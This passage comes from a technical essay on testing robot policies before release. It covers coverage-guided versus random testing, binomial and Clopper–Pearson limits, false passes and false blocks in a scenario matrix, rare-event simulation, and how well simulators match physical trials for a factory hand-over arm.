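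Ticking a box also assumes that the robot behaves alike in all the situations the box contains, which is called the uniformity hypothesis. Alexander and colleagues describe a car that doesn't allow for the extra time a lorry needs to clear a junction. The fault appears only if the two vehicles approach from certain directions at certain moments, and the researchers warn that "you could tick all sixty boxes without running suitable cases". They want developers to justify their choice of boxes with a theory, based for example on what has caused trouble for similar robots or on a systematic breakdown of the environment.

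The intermittent failures in the ROBOVAST robustness tests suggest that the hypothesis needs restating for robots. A robot that behaves differently in repeated runs of the same configuration can't behave alike in every situation in a box. At best, it has a similar chance of failing in each situation.

### Experiments with seeded faults

Researchers can test a coverage measure by planting faults in a robot's software and counting how many the tests reveal. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) compared tests guided by situation coverage with random ones. Their simulated car had to find a target on a small road network without hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road or crossing the centre line. They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the previous junction, and from the target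 to the nearest obstacle. Each distance had six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

The guided method drew 20,000 random maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The random method ran every map it drew, for the same amount of computing time. Both ran each map seven times, with a different software fault each time, such as a halved distance at which the car could detect road markings. Hawkins and Alexander repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

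| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

The guided method more than doubled coverage, but both methods found every fault. A guided map was slightly better at revealing faults than a random one, mainly two faults that affect overtaking. Hawkins and Alexander suggest this is because the car overtakes more on long journeys, and the guided method had to include long journeys to fill its cells. A tester could get much of that benefit by making random journeys longer. Random maps were quicker to run, so the random method produced more detections in the same time, about 980 compared with 860.

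A further experiment varied coverage between 38% and 68% and measured how often runs ended in an accident. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in accident frequency (r² = 0.168).

Hawkins and Alexander blame the faults and the car for the weak result. They had planted 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger, because the car had so many faults of its own. About a third of runs included an accident even with no planted fault, and the software counted any accident as detecting whichever fault was switched on, so a map would seem to reveal more than two of the seven faults even if none of them had any effect. They expect coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults are rare and depend on several conditions at once.

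### Repeating the comparison at a junction

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) made the same comparison in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. A car with one camera and automatic emergency brakes met another car at a T-junction. The tests varied the two cars' routes (12 combinations) and eight conditions such as fog, rain and road friction. The guided method counted how often it had used each value and favoured the ones it had used least.

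Tahir and Alexander then planted three faults, one at a time. The first made the car brake only if it detected another car with at least 95% confidence. The second made it ignore cars away from the centre of the image, and the third made it react only to cars that were extremely close. The table shows the number of crashes in 100 runs.

| Planted fault | Random | Guided by coverage |
|---|---|---|
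| None | 30 | 30 |
| High confidence required | 69 | 58 |
| Cars off centre ignored | 54 | 51 |
| Only very close cars count | 40 | 37 |

With each fault, random tests produced more crashes than guided tests, though differences of this size could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander see a different benefit in coverage, which is that it makes the failure rate for each combination of routes more reliable. Random tests may try one combination once and another twenty times, and if the single run crashes, that combination's failure rate is 100%. The guided tests were spread more evenly. This matters for a release gate that sets a limit for every cell, although a tester can get the same benefit by fixing the number of episodes per cell, as the factory does.

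Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment with milder ones. For example, they raised the required confidence from the normal 70% to 80%. They expected guided tests to outperform random ones this time, but random tests again did better overall. With the mildest version of the distance fault, the guided tests recorded 27 crashes, fewer than with no fault. A fault is unlikely to have made the car safer, so random variation and the car's own weaknesses probably hid the fault's effect.

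*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applied situation coverage to a simulated drone that inspects a mine. Five factors with two values each gave 2⁵ = 32 situations. All three injected faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, led to a breach of the safety requirements. The study didn't include a comparison with random tests, so this result doesn't show that coverage helped. A more useful finding came from the situations with total darkness, where the drone flew on for a while and then hit a bar. Darkness was tested only because lighting had been chosen as one of the factors.

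### When coverage should help

Simple probability explains why random tests do so well. If a fault affects a share p of all situations, the chance that n random tests include at least one affected situation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, 50 random tests have a 99.5% chance of including one. The seven faults in the experiment by Hawkins and Alexander were easy to trigger, so 218 random maps were more than enough.

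For a fault confined to one cell out of 216, the chance that random tests reach it falls to 64%, even if they are equally likely to land in any cell. Random tests are seldom spread that evenly. Evenly spread tests would have filled about 64% of the cells in that experiment, but the random maps filled only 36% because the map generator produced some kinds of map more often than others. A method that fills every cell would be certain to reach the faulty one. Coverage should therefore be useful when faults are rare and confined to unusual conditions, provided the cells are defined by the conditions that cause the fault. For example, cells based on distance to a target don't help if the fault depends on the colour of the other car.

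None of these experiments tested an end-to-end learned policy; the CARLA car combined a trained image detector with conventional planning and control. They also used faults planted in software, whereas a policy's weaknesses usually come from gaps in its training. A closer test would train a robot arm without some kinds of scene, such as transparent parts in dim light, and compare how soon each method finds the gap.

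### Choosing a few informative tests

When tests are expensive, a developer may want to run only the few that reveal the most. Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) describes a way to select them, developed for choosing between driving policies in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The method takes the results of some existing policies on every test in a pool and looks for a small set of tests whose average score is close to the average for the whole pool.

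The method treats the choice of tests as a game between two players. One picks the tests, and an opponent picks the policy whose score those tests estimate with the largest error. In Sony AI's example with five policies and five tests, the hardest test identifies the best policy but has an error of 1.4 points on one of the others. A test of medium difficulty has an error of at most 0.6 points on any policy, so it is the better choice. The opponent can also change the weight of each test, because developers may not yet know whether cornering will matter more to them than overtaking. To keep the opponent from being too pessimistic, the method draws N random pairs of a policy and a set of weights, and lets the opponent use only the worst k of them.

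Sony AI raced 46 policies against one another, with 20 races for each pairing. The method kept two of the 46 opponents, one of average strength and one weak. Races against those two identified the same top three policies as the full results, with one twenty-third of the testing.

This works well for ranking candidates but can be dangerous for a release gate. If none of the earlier policies hit a person, the collision cells don't distinguish between those policies, so the method may drop those cells even though the next candidate may be the first to fail there. A developer could use such a method to shorten the daily tests during training, but should still run the full matrix before a release.

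### Coverage of the hand-over arm's matrix

The factory can calculate several coverage figures for its matrix. To count combinations, it needs to add a fourth level, "none", to each of the four stresses. With the three tasks, that gives 3 × 4⁴ = 768 full combinations. Any two stresses have 16 pairs of levels, so the six possible pairings of stresses give 96 pairs of levels. Pairing each task with each stress level adds another 48.

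| Measure | Included | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the matrix | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 90 | 144 | 62.5% |
| Full combinations | 36 | 768 | 4.7% |

All three figures describe the same 720 episodes. A developer who reports "100% coverage" without saying what the percentage is of tells the buyer almost nothing. The figure for pairs is the most useful because the developer can list the 54 missing pairs, each of which combines two stresses, such as a loose camera mount and a weak gripper. Neither the list nor any of the totals can include conditions that the factory never made a factor, such as a second person at the bench.

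Nine more cells would cover all 54 pairs and take 180 episodes. But each of the nine would apply all four stresses at once, and some might be impossible for any policy. If the arm failed, the developer wouldn't know which pair was responsible. Testing the pairs separately would take 54 cells and 1,080 episodes. The factory could run the separate pairs in simulation, where episodes are easier to run, and then test the pairs that caused the most failures on the physical arm.

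## What a pass proves statistically

A cell counts as covered whether the arm ran in it once or a thousand times. The upper limit that a pass puts on the failure rate depends on the number of episodes and their results. If the factory's hand-over arm completes all 720 episodes without a collision, frequent collisions are unlikely, but the true collision rate could still be far too high for daily work. With only 20 episodes per cell, the gate will release some poor policies and stop some good ones by chance.

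### What clean runs rule out

Suppose the arm fails in a share p of the episodes that a cell could contain, and that the outcome of one episode doesn't affect another. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k failures in n episodes:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With no failures, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

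(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean runs in one cell, p is 13.9%. For 720 runs without a collision, it is 0.42%. The "rule of three", p ≈ 3/n, gives almost the same answers without a calculator, 15% for 20 runs and 0.42% for 720. It works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

These are 95% confidence limits, so an arm with a failure rate above 13.9% would have had less than a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. They don't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. Pasch and colleagues ran each configuration 20 times to separate systematic failures from chance ones, which is much easier than showing that failures are rare.

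If the arm makes 1,000 hand-overs a day, a collision rate of 0.42% means about four collisions a day. The limit is even weaker for the most dangerous situation, in which the worker reaches into the arm's path. Only 60 of the 720 episodes test this, and 60 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 4.9%.

When some runs fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing trained control policies, uses it because it is valid for any number of episodes. An arm that barely meets the factory's task rule, with 18 successes in 20 runs, could have a failure rate of up to 28% in that cell.

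Each of these limits has its own 5% risk of being wrong, and the factory has 36 cells. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) handles a similar problem by dividing the permitted risk among all the comparisons. If the factory divides 5% by 36, it can be 95% confident in all its limits at once, but the limit after 20 clean runs rises from 14% to 28%.

*PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers that tested VLAs on physical robots. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. Even 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, according to a table of two-sided 95% intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

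All these figures assume that episodes are independent. *Physical AI* warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) measured the effect of shared tasks in LIBERO-Plus, whose 10,030 scenes come from only 40 base tasks. Treating the base tasks as the independent units made the intervals for differences between models 1.8 to 3.7 times as wide on average, depending on the suite. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so if the arm's 720 episodes were equally dependent, they would be equivalent to only about 50 to 220 independent ones. Dependence on this scale is a serious possibility because the factory's matrix has just three tasks.

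### False passes and repeated attempts

Suppose a candidate collides once in 1,000 episodes on average. Its chance of completing 720 episodes without a collision is 0.999⁷²⁰, or 49%. If a developer submits three candidates with this collision rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.49)³, or 86%.

| True collision rate | One candidate passes | At least one of three passes |
|---|---|---|
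| 1 in 250 | 6% | 16% |
| 1 in 500 | 24% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

This can happen without anyone cheating. If a team trains the same policy with three random seeds, tests all three and releases the one that passes, it has made three attempts, even if it reports only the passing one. The certificate for that policy will show 720 clean episodes, as it would if the policy had been the only candidate.

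The gate's owner can correct for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance. With three attempts, each may use only a third of the 5% risk, so a candidate needs about 985 clean episodes, instead of 720, to support the same 0.42% limit. This works only if the safety engineer records every attempt, including those the team abandoned halfway.

### False blocks

The task rule errs in the other direction, by blocking policies that are good enough. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time in every cell has a 92.5% chance of at least 18 successes in 20 in any one cell. Its chance of doing this in all 36 cells is only about 6% (0.925³⁶). The factory would therefore stop this policy about 94% of the time, even though its success rate is above the required 90% in every cell.

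| True success rate in every cell | Chance of passing one cell | Chance of passing all 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.7% | Less than 1 in a million |
| 95% | 92.5% | 6% |
| 98% | 99.3% | 77% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 96% |

In effect, the factory has set a standard of about 98% or 99%, though it believes it set one of 90%. It might want the stricter standard, but it should know that it has set it.

Under the same rule, a policy that succeeds only 80% of the time in one cell has a 21% chance of passing that cell. An engineer who sees good policies fail will be tempted to allow reruns of failed cells, but allowing up to three tries raises the weak cell's chance of passing to 50%.

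### More runs, pooled limits and sequential tests

More episodes reduce both errors. With 200 episodes per cell and a requirement of 180 successes, the policy with 95% success would pass the whole matrix 96% of the time, and a cell with 80% success would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. But the matrix would grow to 7,200 episodes, which at 30 seconds each would take a physical arm 60 hours instead of 6.

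A less demanding option is a pooled limit, where the factory requires 90% success over all 720 episodes and at least 15 successes in each cell. The policy with 95% success would then pass about 99% of the time. However, a policy with only 80% success in a particular cell would still meet that cell's minimum 80% of the time. Pooling therefore suits cells where a failure causes a delay, but is a poor choice where a failure means a dropped part.

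Sequential tests save episodes by stopping early when the answer is clear, but the stopping rule has to be part of the design. A developer who watches the results of an ordinary test and stops at a favourable moment gets too many false passes. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training and comparing VLAs, calls this "p-hacking". It uses STEP, a sequential method from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) that lets a tester stop early or continue as results come in.

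STEP compares two policies, but an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, shows how the idea could work in a single cell. The tester picks a good success rate, say 95%, and a bad one, say 80%. After each episode, the tester updates a running score for how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good one:

1. A success lowers the score by ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17.
2. A failure raises it by ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, so about eight successes make up for one failure.
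3. If the score falls to −2.99, the cell passes. This takes 18 successes in a row, or 26 successes with one failure.
4. If the score rises to 5.76, the cell fails. Five failures in the first 11 episodes would be enough.

These two boundaries give a bad cell about a 5% chance of passing and a good cell about a 0.3% chance of failing. A policy that is good in all 36 cells would pass the matrix about 90% of the time. Testing it would take a little over 30 episodes per cell on average, or roughly 1,200 for the matrix.

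Comparing a candidate with the policy it would replace can take hundreds of runs. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both policies on the same scenarios can reduce the number needed. *Minimum Sufficient Communication* counts only the scenarios where one policy succeeded and the other failed, and accepts a policy if the evidence indicates that it is at most five percentage points worse than the reference.

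### Fresh scenarios for each release

Repeating the same test adds little evidence. If the simulator and the policy both give identical results every time, running the same 720 scenarios ten times provides no more evidence than running them once.

A suite also becomes less informative as developers train on scenes like those that earlier candidates failed. The binomial formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample that had no influence on the policy, and this is no longer true after a few rounds. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) shows that a fixed test can require little skill. Simple policies that received a number identifying the task, instead of an instruction they had to understand, scored highly on LIBERO and another benchmark, CALVIN.

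The safety engineer could therefore draw new part positions in each cell for every release and keep them from the training team. After the release decision, the scenarios can join the team's regression tests, but they should never be used to decide a release again. Running the current policy on the new scenarios too would keep the comparison between versions fair. A small drop on fresh tests, like the one at ANYbotics, can be random, so the developer needs enough new scenarios to tell a real decline from chance variation.

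### Stress tests and the failure rate in use

A limit of 0.42% applies to the population of scenarios the tester sampled. It applies to the factory floor only if each scenario comes up as often in the test as it does there. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) builds this dependence on the scenario mix into its definition of performance, an average over environments drawn from a stated distribution of real ones.

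Stress suites deliberately break this condition. Hands rarely enter the arm's path at the bench, but they do so in one twelfth of the matrix. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain that a developer can still estimate the failure rate in use by weighting each group of scenarios by how often it occurs:

failure rate in use = sum over all conditions of (share of use × failure rate in that condition)

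The table applies this to invented figures for the hand-over arm.

| Condition | Share of hand-overs | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 1% | 0.97% |
| Camera mount loose | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Worker reaches in | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.47% |

A plain average of the three failure rates would be 13.7%, but no factory encounters the three scenarios equally often. In a busier workshop where workers reach in during 10% of hand-overs and only 88% are ordinary, the same arm, with the same policy and test results, would fail 4.08% of the time.

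The hand-over arm's matrix can't supply these figures even with the right weights, because all 36 cells contain a stress. Ordinary hand-overs make up nearly all of the arm's work, and the factory has no episodes of them. Coping with stress doesn't guarantee that the arm will do at least as well without it. That inference is sound for a bridge, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that it depends on continuous behaviour and identifiable stress factors, which software normally lacks. The inference can also fail for learned policies. The A-FAR policy, trained only with blocked views, did worse with a clear view than with its usual blocked one.

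The factory therefore needs a large group of unstressed episodes, because that group carries 97% of the weight and contributes most to the uncertainty in the overall failure rate. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 hand-overs can add at most 1 in 10,000 to that rate, even if the arm always fails in it. Stress tests still help find faults, but Zhao and colleagues consider them closer to debugging than to acceptance testing. They also note that the frequency of each condition in use is hard to estimate and changes over time.

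### How much testing a low rate requires

Even with perfectly representative scenarios, low failure rates take a great deal of testing to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, rearrange the zero-failure formula to give the number of clean runs needed for a confidence level C and a reliability R, which is the chance of no failure per run:

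n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Supporting a collision rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 episodes without a collision (n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999)). If one collision occurs, the required total rises to about 47,000. At 1,000 hand-overs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still means a collision every ten days on average. Supporting a rate below one in a million would require about 3 million episodes without a collision.

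Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing that self-driving cars match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would require about 96 deaths. At the American rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

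Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft software before there were self-driving cars, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also showed that fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough, because the last few faults appear so rarely that finding them takes nearly as long.

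Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for a certain time without failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running as long again before it fails. After 720 clean hand-overs, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is roughly 720 / (720 + 1,000), or 42%, which is probably much lower than a manager would guess after seeing a perfect test.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that can be tested much faster than they operate. They thought it irrelevant to flight controls, but it fits simulated robots fairly well. Kim ran 30,000 simulated episodes for *ROBOGATE* in less than a day. Time is therefore no longer the obstacle to testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the result's relevance to the real robot depends on whether the simulated arm behaves like the real one and whether the scenarios resemble the work.

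Testing alone can't establish the low failure rates that safety engineers expect of protective functions. Alexander and colleagues write that it can't support a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 10,000 hours. A protective stop is usually limited to one dangerous failure in a million hours, and showing by testing that it meets this limit would require running one arm for over 340 years without a failure.

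### Estimating rare collisions in simulation

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs by concentrating on scenarios that come close to failure. One such method, multilevel splitting or subset simulation, replaces one tiny probability with a chain of larger ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists driving policies among the method's uses. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation* (2011) explains that the method needs only the system's inputs and outputs, which makes it suitable for a neural network.

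Suppose the factory wants to know how often the arm hits a worker's hand. It first writes a scenario model, which gives the probability of each hand path, lighting level and other variable at the bench. It also chooses a score, the smallest distance between gripper and hand during the episode. The estimate then goes like this:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the model, simulate them and record the score for each.
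2. Keep the 100 closest approaches. If they all came within 20 centimetres, the chance of getting that close is about one in ten.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 scenarios until there are again 1,000. Accept or reject each change according to how probable the new scenario is under the model, and reject any in which the gripper stays more than 20 centimetres away.
4. Find the closest 100 of the new set. They might all be within 11 centimetres. Among scenarios closer than 20 centimetres, then, about one in ten comes closer than 11.
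5. Repeat until at least a tenth of the scenarios in a set end in a collision.
6. Multiply the probabilities.

If the method passes through four levels, and 200 of the 1,000 scenarios in the fifth set end in a collision, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. This estimate takes about 4,600 simulated runs. The same number of ordinary random runs would have a 9% chance of including at least one collision.

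The estimate is reliable only if three assumptions hold. First, the simulator has to be accurate in near-misses, where a small error in braking or contact decides the outcome. Second, the scenario model has to include the hazard and give the right probabilities, including for combinations such as a fast hand in dim light. Third, selecting scenarios with smaller distances has to lead towards collisions. If the worst collisions happen when the arm suddenly swings from a safe distance, the method's first step will discard the scenarios that lead to them. The 1,000 scenarios at each level are also variations on 100, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would. Repeating the whole procedure several times shows how much the estimate varies.

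Importance sampling, a related method, makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then weights the results to correct for this. If dim light is 100 times as common in the test as at the bench, each collision in dim light counts as one hundredth of a collision. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) used an adaptive version to estimate probabilities down to 1 in 100,000 on numerical examples. The correction is unreliable if the tester rarely samples some of the conditions that cause failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, warns that a few failures can then receive enormous weights and make the estimate useless.

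Adaptive stress testing trains a search program to find the most probable disturbances, such as sensor noise, that cause a failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system with this method and with another that trains a generative model to produce failures. Both methods found rare failures in simulation where ordinary random testing found none. This is strong evidence that a system can pass a random test and still have faults. But if such a search finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the search didn't sample scenarios at random.

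### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure formula ignores what the factory already knows about the arm, such as its separate stop, brakes and slow top speed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of knowledge in a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the collision rate is below one in a million". The method then uses whichever detailed set of beliefs fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer.

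If θ is the initial confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the rate the factory wants to claim, the confidence after n clean episodes is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the factory starts out 90% confident (θ) that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million (ε), it needs about 7,500 clean episodes to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is a quarter of the usual 30,000. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs about 52,000. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, where the two levels of initial confidence required 69 million and 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million.

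Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the initial 90%, so the factory has to justify that figure. A conventional stop that engineers have verified could support it, but a neural network that nobody can inspect could not. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this problem with the example of an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand, and who therefore has to believe in the million-hour figure almost from the start. A single failure can also reverse the advantage. For one stricter claim about cars, one death raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million by the classical method.

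The same work shows how frequent updates add to the testing needed. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the claim, and the company then updates it. The new version needs another 19 million clean miles if assessors are 99% confident that it is no worse, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident. Retraining can make a robot policy lose skills, so 99% confidence would be hard to defend without new tests.

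*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) adds that the records must be detailed enough. If a log records that a safety monitor made an error but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, even a cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Developers can also combine evidence about separate parts. If the arm's policy makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hand-overs, and the stop fails to catch one such movement in 1,000, collisions should occur once in a million hand-overs. Each rate takes about 3,000 clean trials to support, compared with 3 million for the whole system. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A dark glove that hides a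 hand from the policy's camera may also hide it from a camera-based stop. If that happens once in 100,000 hand-overs, the true collision rate is at least ten times the calculated one. Independence is easier to defend with a light curtain, which detects the hand by a different physical principle.

### Many rare hazards that nobody listed

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has argued that their remaining risk may come from a very large number of hazards, each so rare that no one has thought to list it. Fixing the hazards that turn up would then barely reduce the total risk.

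Two robot arms that each collide once in 1,000 hand-overs can differ in how much testing helps to improve them. The first arm has a single fault, so once a test reveals it and the developer fixes it, the collisions stop. The second has 10,000 different faults, each of which causes a collision once in 10 million hand-overs. A test of 720 representative episodes is as likely to reveal a collision in the second arm as in the first, but fixing the cause lowers the second arm's collision rate by only one part in 10,000.

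Evidence from conventional software offers some support for this picture. A study of large IBM systems found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put these at about a third of all faults, while Zhao and colleagues (2025) put them at over 60%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a test method can find many faults and still do little for safety if those faults would hardly ever have appeared in use.

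A scenario matrix is especially prone to this problem because it contains only the scenarios someone listed. Rare-event simulation has the same problem, since it can't sample a hazard that the scenario model leaves out. Random episodes from real work include unlisted hazards in their natural proportions, so the 30,000-episode limit covers them, provided the episodes come from the actual bench.

The strength of this argument depends on the robot. An arm bolted to a bench, with one worker and three tasks, probably faces far fewer kinds of hazard than a car in a city or a humanoid in a home. A developer can get some idea of the variety of hazards by sorting the failures from realistic trials by cause. If the same few causes keep recurring, fixing them should help a lot. If nearly every failure has a cause the team has never seen before, there are probably many more still to be found, and another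 clean pass through the same 36 cells provides almost no evidence about them.

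## Whether simulated results match physical trials

Passing every scenario in simulation is evidence about the physical arm only to the extent that the simulated and physical arms behave alike. Researchers call the difference between them the sim-to-real gap, and several studies have measured it by running the same policies in simulation and on hardware. Good simulators usually rank the policies in the same order as physical trials do, but the simulated success rates are often far from the physical ones.

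### Two kinds of agreement

A simulator can match physical trials in how it ranks policies, or in how often each one succeeds. Suppose three versions of the hand-over arm's policy succeed in 85%, 75% and 65% of physical hand-overs, and in 95%, 85% and 75% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, so a team could use it to pick the best version. But the factory requires 90%, and a gate using the simulated rates would release the first version, which succeeds in only 85% of physical hand-overs. A gate with an absolute threshold needs simulated success rates to match physical ones under every stress it tests.

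Researchers mostly report three measures, and none of them checks for this:

- Pearson's r shows how closely the simulated and physical scores follow a straight line. It is 1 in the example, even though every simulated score is 10 points too high.
- Spearman's ρ compares only the order of the policies. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed.
- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of ranking mistakes into account. For each policy, it finds the largest physical gap to any other policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps. If the simulator swapped the first two versions, the gaps would be 10, 10 and 0 points, and the MMRV would be 0.067.

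All three look better when the policies differ widely. Successive releases of one product may be only a few points apart, and a simulator that can separate good policies from bad ones may still rank two such releases in the wrong order.

### Paired studies since SIMPLER

SIMPLER, a 2024 benchmark, set the pattern for this work. Its developers adjusted the simulated robot and edited the images to resemble real scenes, and found that VLAs ranked the same in simulation as in physical trials. But it has only four scenes based on Bridge, a widely used set of robot recordings. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically built 70 scenes from the same recordings, and every policy they compared scored substantially lower on these scenes than on SIMPLER. Their physical check covered three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation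 and the physical trials, and the third failed in both, which is encouraging but far too little evidence to validate 70 scenes.

Later studies report high correlations, often from very few policies. In *DREAM* (2026), three policies attempted two tasks on a robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. The simulated success rates put the policies in the correct order, with correlations of r = 0.98 and 0.99, but were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. The gaps in *SimFoundry* (2026) are much larger. The table shows success rates in percent for two of its tasks.

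| Policy | Stacking dishes, physical | Stacking dishes, simulated | Storing a marker, physical | Storing a marker, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100 | 34 | 48 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 64 | 60 | 20 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The MMRV is zero for both tasks, and r is 0.88 and 0.92. With only three policies, though, r would exceed 0.88 roughly one time in six if the scores were unrelated. A gate that required a score of 90% in this simulator would block two policies that never failed on the physical robot. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a perfect physical score corresponds to a simulated score of 34% for one policy and 64% for another.

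A policy can behave differently in simulation and on the robot even when its success rates are similar. *X2Real* (2026) describes a task that one policy completed 100% of the time on the robot and 80% in simulation, but in different ways. The difference in behaviour may not matter for a task score, but it matters for a harm test, because whether the gripper hits a hand depends on its path.

### Learned video simulators

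A learned video simulator is a neural network that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. Nobody has to model the shape, weight and friction of every object, as they would for a conventional simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's video model Veo 2 into such a simulator for a two-armed robot. The policy receives images from four cameras and chooses the robot's movements, the model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then score the video.

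Researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 physical trials across the whole study. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers also edited the simulator's first image to add a coloured cloth as a new background, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated the edited scenes physically. For the strongest policy, simulation and hardware agreed that extra toys reduced success least, a new background reduced it more and a new object reduced it most (r = 0.86). The simulator also showed why the policy failed with new objects. For example, when the policy was told to pick up a pink brush, it went for a more familiar banana instead.

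*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match, with r = 0.983 for six policies in 90 matched sessions each. But its video model received each policy's full sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policy could not react to what the model generated. If the actions came from the physical runs, as the matched sessions suggest, this method can't evaluate a policy that has never run on a robot.

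These simulators can also be too optimistic. *DreamFAR* (2026) compared six combinations of policy and task, with 32 episodes of each in simulation and 32 on the real robot. The correlation was 0.71, and simulated progress tended to exceed real progress. In one run, the simulated t-shirt reached each stage of folding 5 to 10 seconds before the real one. For a release gate, false passes from an optimistic simulator are more dangerous than false blocks from a pessimistic one.

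### Agreement under different kinds of stress

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) has the most detailed comparison by type of stress. It tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 runs in three simulators and 1,115 physical runs. The table shows Spearman's ρ between the simulated and physical rankings.

| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
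|---|---|---|---|
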